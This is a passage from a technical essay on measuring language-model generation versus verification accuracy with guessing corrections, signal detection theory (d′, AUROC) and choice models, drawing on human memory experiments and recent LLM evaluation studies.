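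The choice of grader adds further uncertainty. Over 6,617 free-form answers, the average mark was 0.101 from Claude, 0.082 from GPT-5.1 and 0.066 from DeepSeek, so Claude's average was about 50 percent higher than DeepSeek's. All three graders agreed on 87.5 percent of the answers, but this does not show that f is low, because they could all pass the same wrong answers.

The benchmark also shows that a calculated chance level can differ widely from the measured score of a simple method. For numerical predictions, the grader gives full marks within a margin of one twelfth of the signal's range and half marks within twice that margin. A guess drawn evenly from the whole range would earn 3/12, or 25 percent. But robot signals change smoothly, so the next values are usually close to the last ones. On trajectory prediction questions, a simple linear regression scored 37.2 percent after the correction,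 or 53 percent before it. On another set of numerical questions, the regression's corrected score was 17.8 points below zero.

A regression fitted to the signal uses information about the particular question, so its score is not strictly a chance level, but it is still a useful baseline for judging whether a model understands the robot. Any floor depends on what the guesser is allowed to know, which can range from nothing to the list of common answers or the recent data. A corrected score is hard to interpret unless the study states which floor it used.

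### The effective number of alternatives

Even with the right chance level, correcting for guessing may not make an open test comparable with a closed one. This problem arose when George Miller, George Heise and William Lichten (1951) tested how well people recognise words in noise, varying the number of words from which each spoken word could come. Boothroyd and Nittrouer (1988) report in *Mathematical treatment of context effects in phoneme and word recognition* that, after a correction for guessing, the listeners reached 50 percent recognition with the speech 14 decibels below the noise when they had to choose between two words. With 256 possible words, they needed the speech to be only 4 decibels below the noise, which is ten times as powerful relative to the noise.

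The corrected scores depend on the number of options because listeners often hear part of a word. If they either heard the word or guessed blindly, the number of options would not affect the corrected scores. A faint vowel may be enough to decide between two words but still leave dozens of candidates in a list of 256. The guessing correction removes lucky hits from each test but not this difference in difficulty.

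An open test's effective number of alternatives is the size of the closed test that would be equally hard. Boothroyd and Nittrouer extrapolate from the 1951 data to estimate that this number is about 30,000 words for open-ended word recognition. The estimate is rough because it is more than a hundred times the size of the 256-word set.

The number also varies among open tests. Boothroyd and Nittrouer asked 32 adults to write down short syllables heard in noise, after telling them whether a list contained real words or nonsense. With the speech 6 decibels below the noise, the listeners recognised 22 percent of the words but only 8 percent of the nonsense syllables. Both tests were open, but English has fewer real words than possible syllables. According to Boothroyd and Nittrouer, attempts to explain such context effects as better guessing could not account for their size.

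The similarity of the alternatives matters as well as their number, because similar words are harder to tell apart. Listeners in open tests find a word harder to recognise if many other words sound like it, or if the speaker keeps changing, but researchers had not found these effects in closed tests. *Effects of Open-Set and Closed-Set Task Demands on Spoken Word Recognition* (Clopper, Pisoni and Tierney, 2006) reports four experiments that varied the number and kind of options. Both effects appeared in closed tests when more options that were easy to confuse with the correct word were added. *Interactions between Cognition and Hearing Aid Compression Release Time* summarises the 2006 paper's explanation, which is that a listener in an open test has to compare the word with every candidate in memory, while one in a closed test only has to compare it with the options given.

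These findings cast doubt on the 18-point corrected gap for the basketball scores. When generating, GPT 5.4 had to pick the true score out of hundreds of plausible ones, but when verifying, it only had to accept or reject one score at a time. A vague memory that the home team won a high-scoring game by a wide margin would help it reject many false scores but would rarely be enough to produce the true one. The same partial memory in both tasks could therefore produce the gap. Testing this requires a formula that links the number of alternatives to d′, a measure of evidence strength.

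### Declining to answer

Generation accuracy also depends on whether the model may decline to answer. Koriat and Goldsmith (1994), in *Memory in Naturalistic and Laboratory Contexts*, tested this option separately from answer format. They gave 60 general-knowledge questions to 89 students. Some students wrote their own answers and others chose from five options. Within each format, some had to answer every question and others could skip, with the reward for a right answer equal to the penalty for a wrong one.

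| Format | Forced to answer: correct | Free to skip: correct, of all questions | Free to skip: correct, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer | 47.6% | 47.8% | 76.6% |
| Five options | 67.0% | 61.5% | 76.9% |

When everyone had to answer, students who selected an answer scored 19 points higher than students who wrote their own. Correcting the selection score for its chance level of 20 percent lowers it to 59 percent and narrows the gap to 11 points. When only the students who wrote their own answers could skip questions, as is usual in memory research, the comparison depends on which questions are counted. Those students scored 19 points lower than the selection group as a share of all questions, but 10 points higher as a share of the questions answered. Koriat and Goldsmith found that when both groups could skip, the formats did not differ in the share of answered questions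 that were correct.

When Koriat and Goldsmith later made students answer the questions they had skipped as not worth the risk, 14.4 percent of the written answers were correct, far more than blind guessing would achieve. Subtracting this rate as a chance floor would be wrong, because these answers came from partial knowledge that the students had held back.

How many answers people withhold depends on the incentives. In another experiment, students lost all their winnings if they gave a single wrong answer. The share of written answers that were correct rose to 90 percent, but the students answered only 36 percent of all questions correctly, down from 48 percent. Their total number of correct answers, including those they gave later when they were forced to answer, was about the same.

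A language model that may reply "I don't know" is like the students who could skip questions, while a verifier that has to say yes or no is like those who could not. Warning the generator against mistakes could lower its accuracy over all questions without any loss of knowledge, and the guessing correction would not account for this. The comparison is fairer if both tasks require an answer. Koriat and Goldsmith note that signal detection methods also require this, since they estimate d′ from a verdict on every item.

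## What do d′ and AUROC measure in a verifier?

Youden's J assumes that a verifier either can tell whether an answer is correct or guesses blindly, but a verifier can also be fairly sure. GPT 5.4 may have had only weak evidence for or against some basketball scores, and it still had to answer yes or no. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the early 1950s to study judgments from noisy evidence, allows for degrees of confidence.

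In this theory, each proposed answer gives the verifier evidence that the answer is correct. Correct answers produce more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, so some incorrect answers look more convincing than some correct ones. The verifier accepts an answer if the evidence exceeds its criterion. The simplest version assumes that the evidence follows one normal distribution (bell curve) for correct answers and another for incorrect answers, both with the same standard deviation. d′ (d-prime) is the distance between the two means, in standard deviations.

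To calculate d′, put the mean for incorrect answers at 0, the mean for correct answers at d′ and the criterion at x. Let Φ(y) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below y, and let z be the inverse of Φ, so that z(0.5) = 0. The true-accept rate t and the false-accept rate f are the shares of each distribution above x:

t = Φ(d′ − x) and f = Φ(−x).

Applying z to both gives z(t) = d′ − x and z(f) = −x, and therefore

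d′ = z(t) − z(f).

The usual measure of the criterion, c, is its distance from the midpoint between the two means:

c = x − d′/2 = −½[z(t) + z(f)].

For the basketball scores, z(0.80) = 0.842 and z(0.12) = −1.175, so d′ is 2.02 and c is +0.17. A positive c means the verifier's threshold is above the midpoint, so GPT 5.4 was slightly cautious. If the published margins are 95 percent intervals, the margins are about 0.33 on d′ and 0.16 on c, so c is barely distinguishable from zero.

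The next table shows what would happen if GPT 5.4 had the same evidence but a different criterion. Only the +0.17 row describes its actual verdicts.

| Criterion (c) | True-accept rate | False-accept rate | Balanced accuracy | J | J minus generation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (lenient) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| +0.17 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
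| +1 (strict) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.48 | −0.02 |

d′ is 2.02 in every row, yet a lenient or strict criterion lowers balanced accuracy by ten points and turns verification's lead into a small deficit. In the know-or-guess model, J would not change at all. GPT 5.4 itself had almost nothing to gain from a better criterion, since moving it to the midpoint would raise balanced accuracy only from 84.0 to 84.3 percent. On this model, its errors come from overlapping evidence and not from caution.

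The criterion that maximizes accuracy is ln[(1 − b)/b]/d′, where b is the base rate. At a base rate of 5 percent, GPT 5.4's actual criterion gives 88 percent accuracy, which is worse than rejecting everything. The best criterion, c = 1.46, would raise accuracy to 96 percent. The verifier would then accept only a third of the correct answers and fewer than 1 percent of the incorrect ones.

### The ROC curve and pairwise choice

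The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-accept rate against the false-accept rate as the criterion moves from strict to lenient. A verifier that cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones produces a diagonal line, and a better one produces a curve that bows towards the top left corner. The area under the curve, AUROC, is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for a perfect verifier. AUROC does not depend on the criterion or the base rate.

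AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has more evidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this for doctors who rate how likely patients are to have a disease. This is true because, when the criterion equals the evidence for one incorrect answer, the true-accept rate is the chance that a random correct answer has more evidence than that one. Averaging this rate over all the incorrect answers gives the area under the curve.

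Suppose a verifier scores three correct answers 9, 7 and 4 and three incorrect ones 6, 3 and 2. The correct answer has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, so AUROC is 0.89. A verifier that sees one such pair at a time and always picks the answer with more evidence will be right 89 percent of the time. This assumes that it has no preference for the first or second position and that seeing the answers together doesn't change the evidence for either.

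With equal-variance normal distributions, the difference in evidence between a correct and an incorrect answer has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2).

For the basketball scores, this is Φ(1.43) = 0.92. But yes/no verdicts give only one point on the ROC curve, and many curves pass through it. The area under straight lines from that point to the two corners is (1 + J)/2 = 0.84, the same as balanced accuracy. Any curve through the point whose slope never increases has an area under it between 0.84 and 0.95. Calculating AUROC from the basketball verdicts therefore requires an assumption about the evidence.

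The choice of assumption has a large effect on the corrected gap. Applying the guessing correction to AUROC gives 2 × AUROC − 1, which is 0.68 with the straight lines and 0.85 with the normal distributions. Verification's lead over generation is then 18 or 35 points, from the same verdicts. Much of the larger lead comes from the change of task, because under the normal model it is easier to pick the better of two answers than to judge one alone. The chance level is 50 percent for both tasks, so the guessing correction does not remove this advantage. (The advantage changes again with more than two options.)

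Researchers can avoid the assumption by recording a graded score, such as the probability that a model assigns to "yes", and trying every criterion. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*, a guide for medical researchers, lists the two-line curve as an error when a test has a graded score, because the curve uses only one criterion.

### Unequal variances and perfect scores

A single yes/no result can rank two verifiers in the wrong order. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two imaginary people, Tim and John, who try to recognise 1,000 objects they have seen among 1,000 they have not. Tim says "old" to 900 of the old objects and 500 of the new ones, and John to 800 and 150. John scores higher on accuracy, J and d′. But if Tim became as strict as John, he would accept 850 old objects and 100 new ones, which is more old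 objects and fewer new ones than John accepts.

Tim's d′ is 1.28 with his lenient criterion and 2.32 with his strict one, although his memory is the same. If the distributions were normal with equal variance, d′ would be the same both times. The formula fails here because the strength of Tim's memories varies much more for old objects than for new ones. Brady and colleagues therefore recommend asking people to choose between two items, or collecting enough confidence ratings to draw the whole ROC curve.

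To allow for unequal variances, let s be the standard deviation of the evidence for incorrect answers divided by that for correct answers. Measuring the evidence in standard deviations of the correct answers then gives

z(t) = m + s × z(f),

where m is the distance between the means. This is a straight line with slope s, so researchers who have several points can estimate both m and s. *Forgetting in visual working memory* gives the resulting area as Φ(m/√(1 + s²)). Multiplying the quantity in brackets by √2 gives dₐ, a version of d′ that equals the ordinary one when s is 1.

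In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) estimated slopes between 0.52 and 0.84 for three language models, which means the evidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Human recognition memory typically has a slope of about 0.8. With slopes in Cacioli's range, GPT 5.4's AUROC on the basketball scores would be between 0.90 and 0.92. The equal-variance assumption introduces little error there because GPT 5.4's criterion was close to the midpoint, but it matters much more for a verifier that accepts or rejects nearly everything.

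d′ also has no finite value when a verifier makes no errors on one class of answers, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. A common remedy is to add one half to the counts of acceptances and rejections in each class. If a verifier accepts 50 of 50 correct answers, its true-accept rate becomes 50.5/51 = 0.990. The size of the test then limits d′, so a perfect verifier scores 4.67 with 50 answers of each kind and 5.62 with 200. Such values are not comparable across tests of different sizes. Harder distractors are a better solution than a different adjustment.

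### Pooled and within-question AUROC

Researchers often calculate AUROC by pooling answers to many questions. A verifier can then get a high AUROC by scoring answers to easy questions above answers to hard ones, even if it cannot distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2026) illustrates this with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are correct, and all ten receive a score of 1. One answer to the second is correct, and all ten receive a score of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5.

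Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two abilities with a formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC,

where λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both answers are to the same question. A score that depends only on the question has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5, since every such pair is a tie. If a study has only one answer per question, λ is zero and the pooled figure contains no within-question comparisons at all.

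Even with many answers per question, λ is usually small. Zhou and colleagues tested five models on mathematics and science questions and measured each model's certainty by how strongly it favoured the words it chose. For their main measure, the average AUROC was 0.80 when they pooled the answers but 0.58 for pairs from the same question. About 99 percent of the pooled pairs came from different questions, so the weak within-question result barely affected the pooled one.

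Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong account for some of the difference. Zhou and colleagues also measured how well average certainty ranked questions by the model's accuracy on them, with 0.5 again meaning chance. Dropping the all-right and all-wrong questions lowered this score from 0.74 to 0.67. The within-question figure was about 0.62 when each question counted equally, and the difference between 0.67 and 0.62 was within the margin of error.

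Bulut shows that question difficulty alone can produce a high pooled AUROC. Predicting whether a solution was correct from the success of other attempts at the same problem, without reading the solution, gave a pooled AUROC of 0.87 on 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Bulut also reconstructed a published method that predicts success from a model's internal state after it has written only four tokens (short pieces of text). Its pooled AUROC was 0.85, but its within-problem AUROC was 0.50 on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions to compare. A predictor trained to tell apart solutions to the same problem reached at most 0.56.

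The distinction matters for selection gain because a verifier that picks the best of several answers has to compare answers to the same question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, 2025) asked nine models to judge their own answers and used the judgments to weight a vote among them. Plain 0-or-1 verdicts had the best calibration (agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy), but they ranked the correct answer higher in only 52 percent of same-question pairs. Using the probability that the model assigned to the reply "1" raised this to 62 percent. On average, a vote among ten answers weighted by that probability matched an unweighted vote among 18.6 answers, compared with 11.1 for the plain verdicts.

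Within-question ability varies widely between models. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar self-assessment on five models and four benchmarks and found average within-question AUROCs from 0.44 to 0.72. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports a higher figure, 0.74, for models' stated confidence, but it compared pairs of attempts at questions with the same difficulty score. Those pairs could still come from different questions, and a question of average difficulty may be unusually hard for a particular model.

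The same objection does not apply to the basketball test, because GPT 5.4 judged one true and one false score for every game. A verifier that responded only to a game's difficulty would have a pooled AUROC of 0.5. Pooled and within-game results could still differ. A know-or-guess verifier that knew the results of 68 percent of the games would pick the true score over the false one for the same game 84 percent of the time. If the two scores came from different games, knowing either result would be enough, and its accuracy would rise to 95 percent.

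### Discrimination or bias?

Cacioli applied signal detection theory to 168,000 answers from three small models. Two were versions of Llama 3 and Mistral with instruction tuning (training to follow requests), and the third was a Llama 3 model without it. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Cacioli used the average log-probability that the model gave to an answer's tokens as the evidence for that answer, and predicted that temperature would move the criterion and leave AUROC unchanged.

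AUROC rose with temperature while accuracy fell. For the untuned Llama 3 on one set of questions, accuracy fell from 59 to 34 percent between the lowest and highest temperatures, and AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.86. A shift in criterion cannot explain the fall, because accuracy here measures the answers the models generated, and those got worse. Cacioli attributes the higher AUROC to a wider spread of probabilities, not to better knowledge. The additional errors may also have been easier to detect.

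A second test shows how much the type of error matters. Cacioli measured the probability that each model assigned to correct answers and to its own incorrect ones, and found a dₐ near zero. Replacing the models' own errors with random incorrect answers raised dₐ to between 1.7 and 3.4. The low figure is partly a result of the test's design, since a model tends to write answers to which it assigns high probability. The main AUROCs also come from one answer per question, so they may largely reflect which questions were hard.

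Cacioli concludes that instruction tuning mainly changed Llama 3's criterion, because dₐ was similar with and without it (1.39 and 1.45) while c differed by about half a standard deviation. The AUROCs contradict this, because they were 0.77 with tuning and 0.84 without, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. If the distributions were normal, the tuned model's dₐ of 1.39 would imply an AUROC of 0.84 rather than 0.77. The mismatch is worse for Mistral, which had a dₐ of 1.97, implying an AUROC of 0.92, but a measured AUROC of 0.71, the lowest of the three. The paper's printed formula for dₐ multiplies the wrong z-score by s, which may be only a misprint. AUROC is the safer measure because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions, and it suggests that tuning did affect discrimination.

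Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied a different yes/no judgment, whether a situation calls for action. On a benchmark that tests when to use a software tool, two models discriminated about equally well (balanced accuracy 0.65 and 0.64) but had opposite biases. Gemma 2 9B rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini often used it when it should not have.

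The researchers then wrote 1,880 questions about physical situations, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. They used a fixed rule to calculate how much each action would help, which let them compare the criteria of 44 models on one scale. Of the 21 models with a well-determined criterion, 18 were too reluctant to say yes. The researchers also tested 16 models on reworded questions in which "no" meant acting. Four of these models turned out to mostly prefer the word "no", while the other 12 remained reluctant to act.

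To test whether bias and discrimination can change separately, Dong and colleagues trained four models in two ways. One method taught each model to imitate a copy of itself whose internal activity they had altered to favour action. The other trained it on the correct answers. The table gives accuracy on held-out questions.

| Model | Before training | After imitating the altered copy | After training on correct answers |
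|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

Imitation made all four models more likely to act, with no statistically significant change in discrimination, but the data rule out a large change for only two of them. Training on correct answers improved discrimination and moved the criterion close to neutral, and both contributed to its larger gains. The improvement in discrimination did not carry over to other benchmarks.

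The shift in criterion did carry over, and its effect on accuracy depended on how readily each model already acted. The two Qwen models gained up to five points of balanced accuracy on benchmarks where they had been too cautious. On another benchmark, Mistral Small 24B already used a tool in nearly every case that needed one, so becoming readier to act only added mistakes, and its accuracy fell by about ten points.

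## Can the choice of correction reverse the result?

The guessing correction and d′ can lead to opposite conclusions about which ability is stronger, even when applied to the same scores. Psychologists encountered this problem in 1969 while comparing recall, the human counterpart of generation, with recognition, the counterpart of verification.

In *Recognition vs. Recall*, Freund, Brelsford and Atkinson (1969) taught eleven Stanford students to pair nonsense syllables with the digits 1 to 9. In each session, students went through 54 syllables ten times. Each time a syllable appeared, the student had three seconds to respond, and then the computer showed the correct digit. On a recall test, the syllable appeared alone and the student typed one of the nine digits, guessing if necessary. On a recognition test, the syllable appeared with the correct digit and one wrong digit, and the student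 chose between them. The chance of guessing correctly was therefore 1/9 on recall and 1/2 on recognition.

A third of the syllables were always tested by recall and another third by recognition. For the rest, the students did not know which test was coming until it appeared on the screen. Not knowing made no difference to their scores on either test, so they were not studying differently for recall and recognition. Any difference between recall and recognition scores had to arise when the students used what they had learned.

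Recognition had the higher raw scores and kept a statistically significant lead after the guessing correction. Freund and colleagues expected d′ to shrink this lead. Instead, recall came out ahead. They illustrate the reversal with one pair of scores:

| Measure | Recognition (two options) | Recall (nine options) | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.80 | 0.60 | Recognition |
| Guessing correction | 0.60 | 0.55 | Recognition |
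| d′ | 1.19 | 1.70 | Recall |

Unlike the guessing correction, d′ accounts for the chance that each extra wrong digit might look more convincing than the right one. A student with a d′ of 1.19, enough to score 80 percent with two options, would score only about 42 percent with nine, so a student who scores 60 percent with nine must have stronger evidence.

The two methods give opposite rankings over a wide range of scores. If recognition is at 80 percent, this happens whenever recall is between 42 and 64 percent. Both methods rank recognition higher when recall is below that range and rank recall higher when it is above.

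| Recognition score | Recall scores for which the methods disagree |
|---|---|
| 60% | 18% to 29% |
| 70% | 28% to 47% |
| 80% | 42% to 64% |
| 90% | 63% to 82% |

The range disappears only when both scores are at chance or both are perfect. The students' average scores fell within the range. Freund and colleagues concluded that the question of which is superior "remains meaningless until the correction for guessing is specified and defended." They thought a defence had to rest on a theory of what a memory contains.

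### A choice among m candidates

The d′ values for nine options come from a formula for choosing among m candidates. As with yes/no verdicts, the evidence has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on d′ for the correct candidate and on 0 for each of the m − 1 wrong ones. The chooser picks the candidate with the most evidence. The probability of a correct choice is then

P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)ᵐ⁻¹ dx,

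where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and the integral covers all values of x. The first factor is the probability density for the correct candidate having evidence x. The second is the probability that all m − 1 wrong candidates have less than x. With two candidates, the formula reduces to Φ(d′/√2), the accuracy in a pairwise choice.

The integral has no simple solution for large m, but Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, found that Φ((d′ − μ)/σ) approximates it to within a quarter of a percentage point. They tabulate μ and σ for up to 1,000 candidates. μ is close to the average evidence for the most convincing wrong candidate, so accuracy is about 50 percent when d′ equals μ. As the number of candidates grows, μ rises slowly, from 1.35 with eight to 2.50 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000.

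Generation can be treated as the same kind of choice, in which a model weighs m possible answers and writes the one with the most evidence. This requires some strong assumptions:

- The model considers every candidate. If the right answer never comes to mind, generation fails even though the model might have recognised it.
- All the wrong candidates are equally plausible. In practice many hardly compete, so m has to be the effective number of alternatives and not the number of answers that someone could write down.
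- The evidence for each candidate varies independently. It may instead rise and fall together, for instance if every possible score of a famous game seems familiar. Such shared variation makes yes/no verdicts less accurate but cancels out when candidates for the same game compete.

Knoblauch's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice* documents an R function that converts an accuracy and a value of m into d′. The function also relies on the independence assumption.

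Under these assumptions, a single strength of evidence predicts both scores. The next table gives the yes/no verification accuracy of an unbiased verifier, Φ(d′/2), and generation accuracy for two numbers of candidates.

| d′ in both tasks | Verification | Verification after the guessing correction | Generation, 100 candidates | Generation, 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 38% | 8% | 2% |
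| 2 | 84% | 68% | 32% | 12% |
| 3 | 93% | 87% | 68% | 41% |
| 4 | 98% | 95% | 92% | 76% |

At a d′ of 2 with 1,000 candidates, verification accuracy is 72 points higher than generation accuracy before the guessing correction and 56 points higher after it, even though the evidence is equally strong in both tasks. Under the know-or-guess model, the corrected gap would be zero. If evidence is graded, we should therefore expect a large corrected gap, and a small one may mean that generation is unusually accurate.

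### Rescoring the basketball results

GPT 5.4's verdicts on the basketball scores gave a d′ of 2.02, and its generation accuracy was 0.50. If the model was choosing among ten candidates when generating, that accuracy corresponds to a d′ of 1.48, so verification is higher. With 100 candidates, the generation d′ is 2.50, and with 1,000 it is 3.24, so generation is higher. The two are equal at about 30 candidates.

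This reversal point could be anywhere from about 13 to 75 candidates, if the published margins are 95 percent intervals and the errors are independent.

Even so, there are far more than 75 plausible basketball scores, since even the most likely one is right only about once in 900 games. With 1,000 candidates, a d′ of 2.02 predicts a generation accuracy of 12 percent, but GPT 5.4 got 50 percent. Generation is therefore clearly ahead by this measure, whereas the guessing correction put verification ahead by 18 points.

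The comparison may be unfair to verification because the false scores in the test were near misses, which were harder to reject than a typical wrong score. The verification d′ of 2.02 therefore understates the evidence against most of the candidates. One way to allow for this is to count only the near misses as rivals. If each false score changed one team's points by 1 to 10 in either direction, each game had 40 possible near misses. A generation accuracy of 0.50 would then correspond to a d′ of 2.16, which is too close to 2.02 to separate the two abilities. If both teams' points changed, each game had 400 possible near misses, and the d′ for generation would be 2.97. Generation is still ahead in that case, even though the calculation ignores every score further from the truth.

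Variation shared across candidate answers could also explain the result. If the evidence for different scores of the same game had a correlation of about 0.6, a d′ of 2.02 on yes/no questions would become 3.24 in a choice among candidates, and verification and generation ability would be equal at 1,000 candidates. Yes/no verdicts alone are not enough to estimate that correlation.

### All-or-nothing knowledge, normal evidence and the Luce rule

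The answer for basketball depends on which model of knowledge is right. The know-or-guess model and the normal model are two possibilities, and a third comes from the theory of choice. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that people choose each option with a probability proportional to its strength. Adding a third option then leaves the relative odds of the first two unchanged. If the correct option has strength e^β and each wrong one has strength 1, the probability of a correct choice among m options is

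P = e^β / (e^β + m − 1).

Machine-learning researchers call this rule softmax. Like the normal model, it allows for degrees of evidence, but it predicts that accuracy falls faster as the number of options grows.

If an unbiased verifier is right 84 percent of the time, the know-or-guess model implies that it knows 68 percent of the answers and would generate that share correctly for any number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the normal model implies that it would generate 12 percent correctly, and the Luce model about 3 percent. In the Luce model, e^β is the square of the odds of a correct verdict, or (0.84/0.16)² ≈ 28, and generation accuracy is 28/(28 + 999).

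*How do people build up visual memory representations from sensory evidence?* (Robinson, DeStefano and colleagues, 2023) explains why the two graded models diverge. The Luce rule is mathematically the same as choosing the option with the most evidence when the evidence follows a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one. A Gumbel distribution has a longer upper tail, so among many wrong options one is more likely to look very convincing. The paper also suggests that a person who adds up or averages many small signals about an option ends up with roughly normal evidence, while the evidence of someone who relies on the single strongest signal is closer to a Gumbel distribution.

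For the basketball scores, the graded models give nearly the same reversal point. The Luce strength from GPT 5.4's two rates is

e^β = (0.80/0.20) × (0.88/0.12) ≈ 29.

Generation accuracy is 50 percent when m − 1 equals this strength, which again means about 30 candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the Luce model predicts 3 percent, so GPT 5.4's 50 percent looks even more impressive. The choice between all-or-nothing and graded knowledge therefore matters most here, because assuming all-or-nothing knowledge puts verification ahead at any number of candidates, while assuming graded knowledge puts generation ahead above 30.

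### Tests on human memory

One can test the three models by changing only the number of options. The know-or-guess model predicts that the guessing-corrected score will stay constant, the normal model predicts that d′ will, and the Luce model predicts that β will.

Robinson and colleagues compared the two graded models this way. In one experiment, 30 people saw four coloured circles for a second, then picked the colour of one of them from 2, 4, 8 or 16 options. In another, 30 people saw five photographs of objects in quick succession, then picked one of them from 2, 4 or 8 options. Participants in both experiments did not know the options in advance, and all the options stayed on the screen, so a longer list added little to what they had to remember.

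| Options | Colours: d′ | Colours: β | Objects: d′ | Objects: β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.79 | 2.42 | 1.42 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 1.86 | 2.50 | 1.49 | 1.96 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 2.85 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 3.07 | – | – |

d′ changed little, while β rose by 27 percent in the first experiment and 35 percent in the second. A single d′ for all conditions also fitted people's choices significantly better than a single β. The rise in β is roughly what the normal model predicts. Smith (1982), in *Simple algorithms for M-alternative forced-choice calculations*, gives a conversion between the two measures that works well for up to about 11 options. According to this conversion, if d′ stays constant, β should rise by nearly a quarter between two and eight options.

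The results are also hard to reconcile with the know-or-guess model of memory, although Robinson and colleagues did not test it. Under that model, the guessing-corrected score should not change with the number of options. But a person with a d′ of 1.52, the average when the researchers fitted one value to all the object tests, would have a corrected score of 72 percent with two options and 50 percent with eight.

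The evidence for the normal model is not overwhelming. Robinson and colleagues note that d′ varied less between conditions than β did, but β has larger values to begin with. As a share of the average, the standard deviations for the objects were 16 percent for d′ and 20 percent for β. d′ also rose slightly in that experiment. In an earlier study using sounds, Treisman and Faulkner found that d′ fell as options were added, perhaps because listeners had to hold more of them in memory. A 2021 comparison of memory models by Oberauer favoured the Luce rule. Robinson and colleagues reply that Oberauer judged the models only by how well they fitted the data, which can reward a more flexible model. None of these experiments used more than 16 options, so using d′ for 1,000 candidates is a long extrapolation.

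Other research on human memory is divided about whether knowledge is graded. In *Testing the foundations of signal detection theory in recognition memory*, Kellen, Winiger and colleagues (2021) derived testable consequences from five properties of signal detection models, including independent evidence, and concluded that their experiments strongly supported the theory. But *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory* describes mixed findings, in which people seem to use graded evidence when they rank items and all-or-nothing memory in some yes/no and two-option tests with confidence ratings.

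The 1969 experiment suggests that students can have partial knowledge of an answer. Freund and colleagues observe that a student who remembers only that the answer is a high number can choose between 2 and 8 but will often fail to recall the exact digit. They also tried to explain response times by assuming that every answer was either a retrieved memory or a guess. This explained why correct recognition responses were about a tenth of a second slower than correct recall, since more of them would be lucky guesses, but the predicted times did not match the data.

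### Tests on language models

An equivalent test on a language model would ask the same questions with 2, 10, 100 or more options, drawing the wrong options at random from one pool and shuffling the order of the options. Whichever measure stayed constant as the number of options changed could then be checked against the model's yes/no verdicts and open answers to the same questions. Two studies from 2026 contain most of the first part of this test, although neither was designed for this purpose.

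In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) asked five models to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error in a list of 4 to 100 sentences. They tested the same 30 incorrect sentences 1,000 times each at every list length, with new distractors (correct sentences) and a new order each time. The next table covers the harder of their two pools of distractors. The guessing-corrected scores are from the paper, and d′ and β are calculated from its reported accuracies. Each cell gives the result with 4 options, then with 100.

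| Model | Guessing-corrected score | d′ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% → 86% | 3.7 → 3.7 | 5.5 → 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% → 71% | 3.3 → 3.1 | 4.7 → 5.5 |
| A.X-4.0 | 85% → 56% | 2.4 → 2.7 | 3.2 → 4.9 |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 90% → 20% | 2.7 → 1.6 | 3.6 → 3.3 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 75% → 13% | 1.9 → 1.3 | 2.6 → 2.8 |

Lee and Son interpret the drop in the corrected score as a sign that tests with few options overstate a model's competence. For the first three models, most of the drop is what the normal model predicts from adding rivals, with little or no loss of evidence. Gemini 3 Pro's d′ is almost the same at both ends. (An appendix gives it a slightly lower accuracy with 100 options, which would make its d′ there 3.5.)

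The last two models did much worse than a constant d′ predicts, and their β was steadier. This only weakly supports the Luce rule, because the formula for d′ assumes no preference for any position, and both models favored early sentences. With 100 options, HyperCLOVAX-Think picked one of the first ten sentences over 50 percentage points more often than it should have, and EXAONE 4.0 did so about 31 points more often. Adding irrelevant text usually had little effect, so longer prompts were not the main cause. However, English text sharply lowered HyperCLOVAX-Think's accuracy with the easier distractors.

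The know-or-guess model fits better with those easier distractors. A.X-4.0's corrected score barely changed, falling from 97 to 95 percent, while its d′ rose from about 3.3 to 4.3. The rise in d′ would mean that A.X-4.0 gained evidence as the list grew longer, which would be very strange. A simpler explanation is that it reliably spotted most of the 30 errors and usually missed one or two.

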